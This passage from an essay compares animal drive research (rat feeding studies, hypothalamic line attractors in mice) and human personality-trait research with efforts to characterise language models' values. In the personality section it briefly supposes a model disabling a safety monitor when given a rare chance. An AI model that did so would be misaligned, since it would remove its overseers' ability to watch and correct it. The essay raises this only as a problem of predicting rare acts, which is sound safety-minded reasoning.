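A ceiling effect can't explain why the rats overate but worked less hard for food. If their hunger had risen, they should have worked at least as hard as before, and if it had fallen, they shouldn't have overeaten. Similarly, the preferences researchers fit to a language model's choices can fail to match its other behavior.

Diluting the food produced the same split. *Choice of diets of differing caloric density by normal and hyperphagic rats* recounts that when food is mixed with kaolin, a clay with no calories, normal rats eat more of it and keep their calorie intake constant, as long as the dilution is below about 30 to 50%. In 1950 G. C. Kennedy confirmed this for normal rats but found that rats with hypothalamic damage ate less of the diluted food. He thought the damage had made them fussier.

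The dissociation has limits, because some later experimenters found that rats with this damage worked about as hard as normal rats if they had learned the task before the operation. Part of the original deficit may therefore have come from the difficulty of teaching an obese, recently operated animal to work for food. The overeating still needs an explanation other than a simple increase in hunger. The damage might, for example, weaken the signals that end a meal. In that case, two numbers, one for starting to eat and one for stopping, would fit the rats' eating better than one.

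### Hungry rats and thirsty rats

Measuring hunger and thirst together raises further difficulties. In *Eating and drinking as a function of maintenance schedule*, Verplanck and Hayes deprived 12 rats of food, water, or both for 21 hours at a time, and recorded how much they ate and drank during and after that period. Rats without food drank only 41% as much as usual and rats without water ate only 57% as much, which the researchers summed up as "thirsty rats are hungry rats and vice versa".

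This weakens some of the evidence for a general drive. Suppose a rat learns to press a bar for food and later presses it when the experimenter has taken away only its water. The rat may be pressing because it is hungry, since a rat without water eats only about half its normal amount. Its pressing is therefore not clear evidence that thirst can drive a habit learned under hunger.

The next hour of the experiment is even more awkward for a single hunger number. The table shows how many grams of food the rats ate in that hour, depending on what they'd had before and whether water was present:

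| Available during the previous 21 hours | Food eaten with no water present | Food eaten with water present |
|---|---|---|
| Food and water | 2.52 g | 3.60 g |
| Food only | 1.11 g | 5.55 g |

Rats that had gone without water looked less hungry than the others when the cage had no water, but hungrier when it did. A single hunger value that stays the same across tests can't produce both rankings. Drinking reversed in the same way, since rats that had gone without food drank less than the others when only water was present but more when both food and water were.

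Two drive strengths, hunger and thirst, might be enough to describe the rats from the dry period if the description also includes how the two interact. The rats could be hungry and thirsty at once, with thirst suppressing their appetite for dry biscuits until they drink. Hull's sum of all needs can't represent one need suppressing behavior that another need drives.

### Rewards that meet no evident need

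Hull also used drive to explain learning. In his theory, a reward strengthens a habit because it reduces a need or, in the 1949 version, reduces the sensations that go with the need. If that were right, one could predict what would reward an animal from a list of its needs.

In 1950 Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby showed that hungry rats would learn to run to a solution of saccharin, which is sweet but contains no calories. The effect persisted even as the rats drank saccharin day after day and remained hungry. It should have faded if sweetness had become rewarding because it had so often come with nourishment, as a supporter of Hull could argue. Hebb also judged that saccharin's effect didn't come from this association.

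The reverse experiment reduces the need and removes the taste. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, describes several examples. In one, rats would not press a bar that sent nutrients straight to the stomach, but learned to press it when each delivery came with a mouthful of saccharin. In others, rats worked for stomach feeding alone but took in only about 30% of their normal calories. Dogs that received a full day's calories through a vein kept eating their usual meals and soon became obese. Reducing a need can therefore reward an animal a little, but taste seems to account for much of the reward.

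Harry Harlow and his colleagues left a mechanical puzzle, made of a pin, a hook and a hasp, in the cages of four rhesus monkeys for 12 days. The monkeys became skilled at taking it apart, even though opening it earned them no food or other reward. Harlow proposed a manipulation drive to explain this.

Other researchers proposed drives toward exploration and curiosity. Hebb accepted that something of the kind was necessary, but he warned against adding too many drives. If each new drive explains only the behavior that led someone to propose it, we need as many drives as there are behaviors. A curiosity drive is useful for prediction only if we can measure it on one task, such as a puzzle, and use the result to estimate how much the animal will explore on another.

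In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes in rats' brains and let the rats press a lever to send current through them. Rats with electrodes in the septal area, near the front of the brain, spent 75 to 92% of the test time pressing. According to Young and Brown, rats pressed about 2 to 10% of the time without the current. A hungry rat on its way to food would stop at the spot where it had received the current.

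Berridge explains that when experimenters delivered the current without requiring the rat to press, the same electrodes often made rats start to eat, drink or mate. This made it very hard for supporters of Hull to maintain that the current imitated the reduction of a drive. In Hull's theory, a current that makes a full rat eat must have raised its drive, which should be punishing, yet rats worked to turn the current on.

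### Hinde's test for a unitary drive

The British ethologist Robert Hinde made a general argument from results like these in *Ethological models and the concept of 'drive'* (1956) and *Unitary drives* (1959). A drive in this sense is an intervening variable, an unobserved quantity that links the causes of behavior to the behavior. Hinde accepted that such a variable could be useful, but argued that it is justified only if the different measures of it agree.

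Miller used thirst to show how an intervening variable reduces the number of relationships needed to connect causes to measures. An experimenter can make a rat thirsty by withholding water, feeding it dry food or injecting it with salt, and can measure the result by how much it drinks, how fast it presses a bar for water or how much quinine it tolerates. Connecting each cause directly to each measure takes nine relationships, but a variable called thirst reduces these to six, three from the causes to thirst and three from thirst to the measures. With ten causes and ten measures, it reduces 100 relationships to 20.

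Six relationships can replace the nine only if the causes affect the measures through thirst alone. If salt increases drinking more than it increases bar pressing, and dry food does the opposite, the six relationships will give wrong predictions, and correcting them means restoring some of the nine. Hinde also objected that a single name encourages people to look for a single mechanism. Activities that serve one function, such as feeding, may share some causes but not all of them.

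The measures can agree in Hinde's sense even if they rise at different rates. If each measure increases with the same hidden variable, whatever the shape of the curve, then all of them must rank the animal's conditions in the same order, apart from noise and ceiling effects. The Spearman correlation between any two measures should therefore be close to 1. Miller's comparison of eating and quinine during deprivation can pass this test. The results from the brain-damaged rats and from the rats that had gone 21 hours without water fail it.

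A defender of unitary drives can argue that two measures of hunger might disagree even when hunger is a single quantity, because eating also depends on stomach size and quinine tolerance on the sense of taste. Some measures also change the hunger they are supposed to measure. A rat that eats its fill is no longer hungry, while one that presses a lever for an occasional pellet stays hungry throughout the test.

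These objections are reasonable, but accepting them means that predicting how much a rat will eat requires knowing its stomach capacity and sensitivity to taste as well as its hunger. As with features that vary by topic, researchers have to specify these influences before seeing the results.

David McFarland and Richard Sibly reopened the question in the early 1970s in *'Unitary drives' revisited*. In their work from that period, they pictured an animal's condition as a point in a space, with an axis for each internal factor or external cue that affects its behavior. They drew lines joining all the conditions in which the animal's tendency to do something was equally strong. For example, if a rat ran equally fast after 10 hours without food when it smelled a rich meal and after 20 hours when the smell was faint, the two conditions would lie on the same line.

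The lines make Hinde's test more exact. If the rat also tolerates the same amount of quinine in those two conditions, and the match holds along every other line, one number can replace both deprivation and smell in predicting running and tolerance. One number isn't enough if the lines for running and tolerance cross. A unitary drive might hold for some responses and some range of conditions but not others, so an experimenter has to check it over the range in which it will be used.

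### Drive as arousal

Hebb defended a general drive on different grounds, though he had earlier thought that psychology could do without one. He had argued that the brain is always active, so only the direction of its activity needed explaining. He cited a school where teachers told more than 600 pupils that they did not have to work unless they wanted to, and that the punishment for disrupting others was to go out and play. Within a day or two, all of the pupils found that they preferred some work to none.

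Hebb had thought that the brain supplied its own motivation, but an experiment at McGill University changed his mind. Students received $20 a day, far more than they could earn elsewhere, to lie still and see, hear and touch almost nothing. Most were content for four to eight hours and then became increasingly unhappy. Some asked 15 to 20 times in 30 hours to hear a talk for six-year-olds on the dangers of alcohol. One student who needed the money left for a job at hard labor that paid $7 or $8 a day. After a few hours, participants also reported that they couldn't follow a train of thought. Hebb reasoned that their thinking should not have broken down if his earlier view had been right.

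Hebb found an explanation in recent work on the brain stem. Signals from the senses reach the cortex, the brain's outer layer, by two routes. The direct route carries information about what is there, and Hebb called this the cue function. The other route passes through a tangle of fibers in the brain stem that mixes the signals and spreads them widely over the cortex. It carries little information, but it keeps the cortex alert enough to use what arrives by the direct route. Hebb called this the arousal function and identified it with general drive, because it energizes behavior without directing it.

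More arousal, unlike more of Hull's D, is not always better. Hebb proposed that animals perform best at a moderate level of arousal, and that they seek stimulation when arousal is low and avoid it when arousal is high. This would explain why students with every bodily need met asked for a dull lecture. His proposal also fits a 1908 experiment in which Robert Yerkes and John Dodson gave animals electric shocks when they failed to tell two visual signals apart. Stronger shocks improved learning on easy problems, but medium shocks worked best on hard ones.

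Hull's equation can also produce a decline if the wrong response starts out as the stronger habit, because more drive then makes errors more frequent. Once the animal has learned the right response, Hull's theory predicts that more drive will help, while Hebb's predicts that too much will still do harm.

Arousal is also a single number, so Hinde's question applies to it. In the 1960s the psychophysiologist John Lacey showed that the usual signs of arousal, such as brain waves, heart rate and sweating, often don't change together, and that heart rate can slow while other signs indicate excitement. Hebb had already expected research to divide the arousal system into subsystems and to find that arousal varies in kind as well as in amount. Even a perfect measure of arousal would show only how alert an animal is, not whether it will eat, fight or explore.

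### Motivation from cues and states together

Incentive theories explain direction without a general drive. According to Dalbir Bindra in the 1970s, a cue that predicts a reward takes on some of the reward's power to motivate. Frederick Toates added in the 1980s that the strength of this power depends on the animal's internal state. In its simplest form, the idea can be written as a product:

motivation to seek food = hunger × strength of the food cue

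This resembles Hull's equation, except that hunger multiplies only the value of food, thirst only the value of water, and salt deficiency only the value of salt. Each state has its own cues, much as each drive in shard theory has its own contexts.

The two theories make different predictions about a place where an animal has often been hungry but has never eaten. If the place has come to trigger a hunger drive, the animal should eat more there. Berridge reports that rats typically don't. But a cue that has been paired with food can make a rat eat when it is no longer hungry. The simple product is therefore inadequate too, since a cue can have some effect when the need is low.

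In the most striking test, rats learned that when a lever came through the wall, they would get a mouthful of water as salty as the Dead Sea. They found the water disgusting and came to avoid the lever. The experimenters then made the rats salt-deficient for the first time in their lives. The next time the lever appeared, the rats were attracted to it immediately, before they had tasted the salt in their new state.

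Hull's theory has no good explanation for this. The rats had never been rewarded for approaching the lever, so D had no approach habit to multiply. A larger D should have strengthened their existing habit of staying away. A record of their past behavior would have led to the same wrong prediction. To predict correctly, an observer would have needed to know what the lever signaled and that salt deficiency makes salt desirable.

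One number per reward isn't enough in incentive theories either, because Berridge and his colleagues found that how much an animal wants a reward can change without a change in how much it likes it. They measured liking by the expressions rats make in response to tastes. Rats, like human infants, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Rats that had lost nearly all of their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, no longer sought food or ate it, but they licked their lips at a sweet taste just as normal rats do. Electrical stimulation that promoted dopamine release made rats eat more without any sign that they liked the food better.

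The facial measure is indirect, but studies of people support the same conclusion. Drugs that block dopamine reduced how much people said they wanted more of a food or drug, but not how much they said they liked it. An observer who inferred liking from how hard an animal works, or wanting from how much it enjoys what it gets, could be badly wrong.

### States that change many responses

The experiments are strong evidence against one drive for all needs. Hunger can suppress drinking, thirst can suppress eating, and a need the animal has never felt before can make one cue attractive but not others. The experiments are also evidence against a single number for each need, at least as a general rule, because the same brain damage can make an animal eat more but work less for food, and because how much an animal wants a reward can change while how much it likes the reward stays the same.

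There is much better evidence for internal states that change many responses together. After Frank Beach castrated male rats, their mating behavior faded over the following weeks. They also took longer to run down an alley to a receptive female, until many stayed in the starting box. Both behaviors recovered when Beach gave the rats daily injections of testosterone. One hormone thus controlled two quite different activities, one of which the rats had learned. Knowing the hormone level would help an observer predict both, although they also depended on a female being present.

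Some states have even wider effects. Certain drugs for Parkinson's disease stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and Berridge reports that 15% or more of the patients who take them develop compulsive urges, for instance to gamble, shop or have sex. Many patients with one urge develop a second or third, and the urges typically subside when doctors reduce or stop the drug. This resembles Hull's general drive more than anything in his own experiments does, since a single chemical change strengthens several unrelated pursuits. But patients on the same drug develop different compulsions, so a doctor can't predict from the dose alone whether a particular patient will gamble or shop compulsively.

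## Brain recordings in which one variable tracks a motivational state

Hull and Hinde had to infer an animal's drives from its behavior. Neuroscientists can now record a hundred or more neurons at once while a mouse fights or mates. In one small brain region, they have found a quantity that behaves much as a drive strength should. It rises as a fight escalates and stays high when the mouse pauses.

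The region is part of the ventromedial hypothalamus, the structure whose damage made Miller's rats overeat. Many neurons there have estrogen receptors. Activating these neurons with light makes male mice attack, and silencing the neurons stops natural fighting. Yet very few of them are active mainly during attacks, and most respond at several stages of an encounter. In *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state* (2023), Nair, Karigo and colleagues therefore looked for a signal in the neurons' combined activity.

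### How a network can hold an intensity

The activity of all the recorded neurons at one moment is a point in a space, like a language model's activation, and the point moves as the activity changes. An attractor is a set of points that the activity tends to return to. If there is only one such point, the network soon loses any trace of its input, because the activity ends up there whatever the input was.

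In a line attractor, the stable positions form a line. A push along the line moves the network to a new position, where it stays, while the effect of a push in any other direction fades. The position on the line can therefore store an intensity and add up a series of inputs. The Transmitter's *Cracking the neural code for emotional states* compares the line to a long gully in a hilly landscape, and position along its floor to the setting of a volume knob.

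Real networks only approximate this, because their activity slips slowly back once the input stops. A simple equation shows how slowly:

x(next) = λ × x(now) + input

x is a running total of its inputs if λ is 1, and it decays if λ is below 1. Its time constant, the time it takes to fall to about 37% of its starting value, is 1/|ln λ| steps, so a small difference in λ near 1 can change it a lot. In a recording with 15 steps per second, a λ of 0.99 gives a time constant of about 7 seconds, and the signal fades between two attacks. A λ of 0.9994 gives about 111 seconds, long enough for the signal to last through a whole fight.

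Nair and colleagues estimated these constants with a model that compresses the neurons' activity into seven or eight variables. The model divides the recording into three or four regimes and, for each one, fits a matrix that predicts the variables one step ahead. Each eigenvalue of the matrix serves as λ for one dimension of the activity. Their line attractor score is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the longest time constant to the second longest. A score near 0 means that no dimension decays much more slowly than the rest, and a score of 1 means that the slowest has twice the time constant of the next slowest.

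The model had no information about when a mouse was sniffing or attacking. It received the distance between the mice and the direction the resident was facing, but it found a similar slow dimension without these inputs.

### Escalating aggression in male mice

The main analysis covered six male mice, each with a male intruder in its home cage. In these mice, one dimension had a time constant of more than 100 seconds, far longer than any other. On a scale from 0 to 1, activity along it averaged 0.30 when the mouse sniffed the intruder, 0.66 during dominance mounting (a mild form of aggression), and 0.82 during attack.

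A single threshold on this number separated sniffing from attack with an F1 score of 0.89. The F1 score is 1 for a perfect classifier and falls with both missed attacks and false alarms. No other dimension separated the two behaviors better than chance. A threshold set on one mouse also worked on the others, which Nair and colleagues took as evidence against a coincidental drift in the recordings. But fights tend to escalate in the same order, so a threshold on a signal that simply rose with time might also work across mice to some extent.

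The pauses between bouts of behavior are better evidence of a motivational state. Nair (2025) explains in *The neural computation of internal affective states* that bouts have a clear start and end, so activity that persists from one bout to the next could be the state behind them. A human observer could not tell the pauses between bouts of sniffing from the pauses between attacks, but a threshold on the slow dimension separated them with an F1 score of 0.83.

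These results apply to mice that escalate gradually. The researchers recorded 14 mice but left eight out of this analysis, five because they attacked without sniffing or mounting first and three because they never attacked.

Nair and colleagues compared all 14 mice and found that the time constant accounted for 77% of the variation in how much of the time a mouse spent attacking. The position on the line changes within minutes, so it measures a passing state. The time constant is closer to a drive in the sense of a stable disposition, if it is stable. But Nair and colleagues did not test whether a time constant measured on one day predicts fighting on another, and a mouse might have a long time constant because it fought for longer.

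The slow dimension accounted for 19.5% of the variance in the neurons' activity. A classifier trained to separate attack from sniffing found a direction that accounted for only 0.3%, so a summary that kept only the largest components would have dropped that direction.

The original fitting method doesn't measure how uncertain its results are, and it can produce spurious oscillations at the boundaries between regimes. Hu, Zoltowski and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Latent Neural Dynamics with Gaussian Process Switching Linear Dynamical Systems*, reanalyzed data from one of the mice with a method that avoids both problems. They found a region where the activity very probably changed slowly, in the same place the earlier model had put the line. The two teams shared members as well as data, so this checks the statistics but isn't an independent replication.

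### Intensity and the choice of action

The slow dimension did not distinguish an attack from the sniffing in the second before it or the pause after it. An observer could tell from the position on the line roughly how far the fight had escalated, but not when the mouse would next bite.

Other neurons may determine which act the animal performs. Nair and colleagues applied the same analysis to the medial preoptic area, a nearby region that promotes mating, and found no line attractor there during mating or fights. Many of its neurons are active during only one act, such as mounting. In three mating males, the region's combined activity rotated instead of building up. Its average rotation from the start of sniffing was 19 degrees during sniffing, 80 during mounting and 132 during intromission.

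The researchers suggest that one region sets the intensity of a state while the other selects actions. That would fit the weighted sum of drives, in which a drive's strength has an effect only by multiplying a score for each action. The suggestion is less secure for aggression, because nobody has shown that the preoptic neurons active during attack help to cause it. The line might also select actions itself, if sniffing gives way to mounting at one level and to attack at a higher one. Even then, the level would determine the action only when the other mouse was male.

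When the male was with a female, the same part of the ventromedial hypothalamus also had a slow dimension, and activity along it rose as he went from sniffing to mounting to intromission. But this dimension depended mostly on different neurons from those behind the aggression line, with an overlap of less than 8%. A high position on the aggression line therefore doesn't imply a high position on the mating line, as it would if both measured Hull's general drive.

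### Moving the network along the line

Recordings alone can't show that these neurons generate the slow activity. They might instead receive it from elsewhere in the brain, or respond to a smell that builds up in the cage. *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* (Vinograd, Nair and colleagues, 2024) tested this by activating selected neurons directly.

The researchers' equipment required the mouse's head to be fixed in place, so it couldn't fight. But many of these neurons also respond when a mouse watches others fight, and about 70% of the neurons that contributed to the slow dimension were the same for fighting and watching. So the researchers recorded nine mice watching a fight and fitted a model with one slow and one fast dimension. They then removed the fighting mice and used a laser to activate the five neurons that contributed most to one dimension, for two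 seconds at a time with 20-second gaps.

When they activated the slow dimension's neurons, activity along that dimension rose with successive pulses and stayed above its starting level between them. It stopped rising after the third pulse, which suggests that the line has an end. When they activated the fast dimension's neurons, the activity left the line and soon returned.

In the most informative test, they moved the activity along the line, then pushed it off. The activity returned to its new position on the line rather than to where it had been before any stimulation. A network with a single resting point would have gone back to that point. Activating randomly chosen neurons had no effect on either dimension.

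The researchers also activated neurons one at a time. Neurons in the slow group tended to excite each other, and the stronger this excitation was in a mouse, the longer the time constant of the group's activity had been while that mouse watched the fight (r² = 0.87 in eight mice). Connection strength did not predict how quickly the activity rose. Input from outside the region may therefore drive the rise, while connections within it sustain the activity.

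Connections between neurons can more easily sustain activity for minutes if the signals they carry are slow. In the researchers' simulations, a network's time constant is the duration of each signal divided by |1 − λ|, where λ now measures how strongly the neurons excite each other. If signals last 0.1 seconds, a time constant of 100 seconds requires a λ of 0.999, and lowering λ to 0.998 would halve the time constant. If signals last 20 seconds, a λ of 0.8 gives the same time constant, and lowering λ by 0.001 would barely change it.

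Mountoufaris, Nair and colleagues, in *A line attractor encoding a persistent internal state requires neuropeptide signaling*, found evidence that the line attractor depends on slow signals. When they used gene editing to disrupt the neurons' receptors for oxytocin and vasopressin, two slow-acting chemical messengers, the line attractor disappeared. According to The Transmitter, the mice also became less aggressive. The editing also weakened the neurons' responses to stimuli that promote aggression, so the loss of the line attractor may not be the only reason aggression fell.

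The laser experiment shows that the slow dimension reflects how the network works, which a correlation with fighting could not establish. The stimulation caused no obvious change in behavior, but the mouse was restrained and had nobody to attack, so the experiment does not show that moving neural activity along the line makes a mouse more aggressive. In earlier work, increasing the stimulation of the whole population produced sniffing, then mounting, then attack, but only about a fifth of those neurons contribute to the slow dimension. A direct test would move a free mouse's neural activity partway along the line in front of an intruder and check whether the mouse behaves as that position predicts, much as researchers test steering in a language model by reading its replies.

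Nobody yet knows which neurons respond to the position on the line and turn it into action, and it is unclear how far the finding extends beyond the hypothalamus. Juan Gallego, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the work, told The Transmitter that stimulating the cortex would probably not bias decisions as easily, because its individual neurons don't correspond as clearly to dimensions. Nair, Vinograd and colleagues (2025), from the group that ran these studies, write cautiously in *The neural computation of affective internal states in the hypothalamus* that approximate line attractors "may" encode the intensity and duration of such states.

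### An axis that comes and goes

*Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* (Liu, Nair and colleagues, 2024) studied female mice, in which a subset of the same kind of neurons controls whether the female accepts a male. In 15 sexually receptive females, the slowest dimension of neural activity had an average time constant of 111 seconds, compared with 25 seconds for the next slowest. Activity along the slowest dimension rose over successive bouts of mating, peaked just before the male ejaculated, then dropped.

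The activity did not depend on continuous contact. The researchers stopped the mating for one to five minutes by activating neurons that put some males in a defensive state, whereas natural pauses averaged 14 seconds. In the females, the activity stayed high for minutes during these interruptions. In three other females, the researchers briefly inhibited the region during mating, which pushed the activity off the line. The activity returned to the line when the inhibition ended.

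Liu and colleagues then followed four females through their four- to five-day hormonal cycle. On receptive days the line attractor score averaged 1.9, meaning that activity along the slowest dimension lasted nearly four times as long as activity along the next slowest. On unreceptive days the score averaged 0.05, meaning that the two lasted about equally long. Removing the ovaries also eliminated the line attractor, and hormone injections restored it.

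The neurons' average response to a male's attempt to mount was the same on receptive and unreceptive days, but the activity lasted for a different length of time. Someone who monitored only the average would have missed this change.

A low reading on this axis is therefore ambiguous. When the researchers measured activity from unreceptive days along the receptive-day axis, it stayed near the low end even while the male mounted. A receptive female who had just met a male would also be near that end, but only her activity could then rise and stay elevated. Telling the two apart would require checking that the slow dimension still exists before reading a position on it.

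When the line is present, position on it tracks the female's acceptance of the male. Across 50 mating trials with six females given extra estrogen, activity along this slow dimension accounted for 62% of the variation in the share of time the female accepted the male. It did not correlate with how much she resisted him or how much she approached and sniffed him. By Hinde's standard, then, it measures acceptance rather than a unitary sexual drive, which should also have increased approach.

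Hunger can change the line attractor for aggression in male mice too. *A line attractor maintains aggressiveness during feeding in "hangry" mice*, a 2025 preprint, reports that moderately hungry mice attacked sooner and more often, and that activity along their line attractor rose faster and was more stable. But when the mice were starving, The Transmitter reports, they became less aggressive and the line attractor disappeared. As with hunger and thirst, the strengths of the two drives are not enough without a rule for how they interact. Here, that rule must include the point at which more hunger starts to suppress attack instead of promoting it.

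## Average traits and single acts, in people and in deployed models

A mouse's position on a line attractor changes within minutes, but a drive is a stable disposition and should last much longer. Psychologists have long tested whether stable dispositions govern what people do. They usually score each person on a trait, such as honesty or aggressiveness, using a questionnaire or ratings from people who know them, and then check how well the score predicts the person's behavior.

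### Trait scores and single acts

In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal, such as a chance to change their answers while grading their own tests. Few children were consistently honest or dishonest. Scores on different honesty tests correlated at only about 0.2 on average, so a child who cheated on schoolwork might well return a coin that nobody would have missed.

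Walter Mischel reviewed decades of research on traits and behavior in *Personality and Assessment* (1968). He found that the correlation between a person's trait score and what they did in a particular situation rarely exceeded 0.3, and concluded that psychologists had greatly overestimated how much broad traits determine behavior.

If a trait and a behavior have a correlation of 0.3, the trait accounts for 9% of the variation in the behavior. If both also follow a bell curve, someone in the top half on the trait has about a 60% chance of being in the top half on the behavior, compared with 50% by chance.

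David Funder and Daniel Ozer answered in 1983 that situations don't predict behavior much better. They took famous experiments in which a change in the situation had altered people's behavior, including Stanley Milgram's studies of obedience, and converted the results to correlations, which came to about 0.4. So 0.3 isn't unusually low for a single influence on behavior, though this doesn't make a trait score any more useful for predicting one act.

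### What averaging does

Seymour Epstein replied to Mischel in 1979 that researchers had been expecting too much of single acts. Whether someone starts a conversation at a party depends on how sociable they are, but also on how they slept and who is standing nearby. Over many acts, the accidental influences tend to cancel out. In four studies, Epstein averaged people's behavior over more and more days or events, and correlations that were low for single days often rose to 0.8 or 0.9.

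Some arithmetic shows why. Suppose any two acts correlate with each other at 0.1 across people, because both depend on the same trait. If we scale the variance of a single act to 1, the trait contributes 0.1 and everything else contributes 0.9. Averaging n acts leaves the trait's contribution at 0.1 but shrinks the rest to 0.9/n, so the average correlates with the trait at

√(0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/n))

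The table gives the results, along with how well the same average predicts one further act:

| Acts in the average | Correlation with the trait | Correlation with the next single act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| 25 | 0.86 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.30 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.32 |

Mischel's low correlations and Epstein's high ones are therefore compatible. Twenty-five acts are enough to measure the trait well, but even someone who knew the trait exactly could predict the next act with a correlation of only 0.32, close to the ceiling Mischel found.

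An employer can use workers' average traits to estimate who will be late most often next year, but not to tell whether a particular worker will take a bribe offered once. Similarly, a developer can use a chatbot's average traits to estimate how many of its next million replies will flatter the user, but these averages help much less in predicting whether the model will disable a safety monitor the one time it could.

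Rare acts may be even less predictable than the table suggests. The last column assumes that the next act correlates with earlier acts as strongly as those acts correlate with each other. If a rare act depends on a drive that ordinary acts never engage, its correlation with them could be zero.

The arithmetic also assumes that everything besides the trait varies independently from one act to the next. In 1982 Mischel and Philip Peake objected that Epstein had mostly averaged over repeated occasions rather than over different kinds of situation. They observed several conscientious behaviors in Carleton College students, such as arriving on time for lectures and keeping neat notes. Students were fairly consistent in any one behavior from one occasion to the next, but different behaviors correlated at only about 0.13, even after Mischel and Peake averaged each one over several occasions.

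Averaging can mislead when all the observations are of one behavior. Suppose the trait contributes 0.1 of the variance, a stable habit specific to each behavior contributes 0.3, and chance contributes 0.6. A student's average punctuality over 25 lectures will then correlate at 0.94 with their punctuality over another 25 lectures, but at only 0.24 with the neatness of 25 sets of notes. More lectures would barely raise the second correlation, because they measure the habit more precisely along with the trait. Observing 25 different behaviors once each would give the 0.86 in the table. A developer who tests a model on a thousand variations of one question faces the same problem, since the result may be highly repeatable and still not apply to other questions.

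### Stable patterns of change

Mischel and Yuichi Shoda later argued that differences in a person's behavior between situations are part of personality and shouldn't be averaged away. With Jack Wright, they studied a summer camp for children with behavioral problems. For six weeks, observers recorded how each child reacted in five situations: when another child teased them or approached them in a friendly way, and when an adult praised, warned or punished them.

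Some children became aggressive when other children teased them but not when adults warned them, and others did the reverse. Suppose one child lashes out at 40% of teasing and none of the warnings, and another lashes out at 40% of the warnings and none of the teasing. If teasing and warnings are equally frequent, both children average 20%, a rate that neither child shows in either situation. An if-then profile records the difference. For example, if a peer teases the first child, that child lashes out 40% of the time.

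A profile is useful only if it lasts, so the researchers removed what was typical of all the children in each situation, split each child's observations in half, and compared the two resulting profiles. For verbal aggression, the correlation averaged a little under 0.5. The profiles were therefore more than noise, but a child's profile from one half of the summer could not precisely predict the profile from the other.

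A profile covering five situations also requires five numbers for each kind of behavior, where a trait requires one, and nobody can list every situation a person may face. Mischel and Shoda reduced this problem by defining situations according to what they mean to the person. For example, a peer can tease the child in the cabin, at lunch or back at school, so a profile based on teasing can apply in places where nobody has observed the child. Shard theory similarly needs a rule for which features of a context activate each drive.

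### A motivational architecture for traits

Psychologists usually derive trait dimensions from factor analysis. The dimensions summarize how people differ, and researchers have tried using correlations between human traits to predict how training changes language models. But factor analysis doesn't show what happens inside a person who scores high on a trait. In *A general motivational architecture for human and animal personality*, Del Giudice argues that explaining this requires a motivational architecture, an account of the mechanisms that produce motivation and how they affect each other.

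The proposed architecture has two main parts. One is a set of motivational systems, each with a built-in biological goal such as safety, status, mating or caring for offspring. The other is a general system for pursuing specific goals, which has no built-in goals. It keeps a list of current goals, selects which to act on next and monitors whether the actions succeed.

Emotions connect the two parts. Suppose someone reading at home hears a window break. The safety system triggers fear, which adds an urgent but abstract goal, self-protection. Fear may also suspend the goal of finishing the chapter and produce an impulse to hide. The goal-pursuit system turns self-protection into a specific goal, such as locking the bedroom door. Moods work more slowly. They combine a record of recent successes and failures with bodily conditions such as fatigue, and adjust several motivational systems at once.

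In this account, people differ in personality because these mechanisms work differently in them. One person's safety system may react to fainter signs of danger than another's. Differences in persistence and restraint underlie traits such as conscientiousness and impulsivity. Two people could therefore have the same trait score for different reasons. One employee might always be on time because they strongly dislike disapproval, and another because they stick to plans.

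One could estimate how sensitive each of a person's motivational systems is and which cues activate it, then derive if-then profiles from those estimates instead of scoring the person on traits. Del Giudice's architecture is still far from making such predictions. Del Giudice calls some of its assumptions plausible but speculative, and the architecture does not specify how many motivational systems a species has or how an animal selects an action.

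### Values in real conversations

Developers can observe far more of a chatbot's behavior than psychologists can of a person's. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a random sample of 700,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude models from one week in February 2025. It kept the 308,210 in which Claude's replies depended substantially on interpretation and not mainly on facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote most of the replies.

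To protect users' privacy, the researchers had language models read the conversations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labeled every value it found in Claude's replies. A value was any consideration about what is good or important that seemed to shape a reply. If a user complained about their role at work and Claude suggested ways to reshape it, the label might be "personal agency". Human reviewers checked a sample and agreed with the labels 98.8% of the time.

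The method found 3,307 different values, with an average of four per conversation. Five were much more common than the rest: helpfulness (in 23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%). Together they made up nearly 24% of all occurrences. Three quarters of the values each occurred less than 0.04% of the time.

Many of the less common values depended on the task. "Healthy boundaries" came up disproportionately often when people asked for relationship advice, "historical accuracy" when they asked about controversial events, and "human agency" when they discussed the ethics of technology. The values Claude expressed also depended on the user. When Claude supported what a user valued, it expressed the same value in 20.1% of cases, compared with 1.2% when it strongly resisted. When users valued deception, mostly while trying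 to obtain harmful content, Claude tended to express honesty and harm prevention.

The most common values varied less than the others, but they still varied widely. Transparency varied least between tasks, yet its standard deviation across tasks was 1.23 times its average. Across the values that users expressed, the lowest ratio was 5.43, for helpfulness. Sparse data may have inflated these ratios, but they give little reason to expect one fixed number per value to describe Claude well in every context.

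A small number of drives could produce a great variety of labels, so the 3,307 values don't rule out a short description. A single drive toward the user's welfare might appear as "healthy boundaries" in one conversation and "patient wellbeing" in another. Huang and colleagues grouped the values by meaning under five headings (practical, epistemic, social, protective and personal). A factor analysis would instead group values that occur in the same conversations, and the resulting groups could be quite different.

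A Claude model labeling Claude's replies may also be biased toward finding them helpful. Agreement from human reviewers reduces this worry but doesn't show what produced a reply, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that conversations alone can't fully determine the underlying values. The overall percentages also don't capture changes within a conversation. A model can drift along the Assistant Axis, a direction in its activations that separates its usual helpful character from others, as a conversation goes on.

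### Forced choices between values

Most of the time, a chatbot can be helpful, clear and honest at once, so ordinary conversations reveal little about its priorities. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) drew 150,000 random pairs from the 3,307 values and had language models write one request for each pair, putting its two values in conflict. In one request, a user who is about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve the company's costs. They also generated versions in which the user leaned strongly toward one of the two values. After filtering, they had more than 300,000 scenarios.

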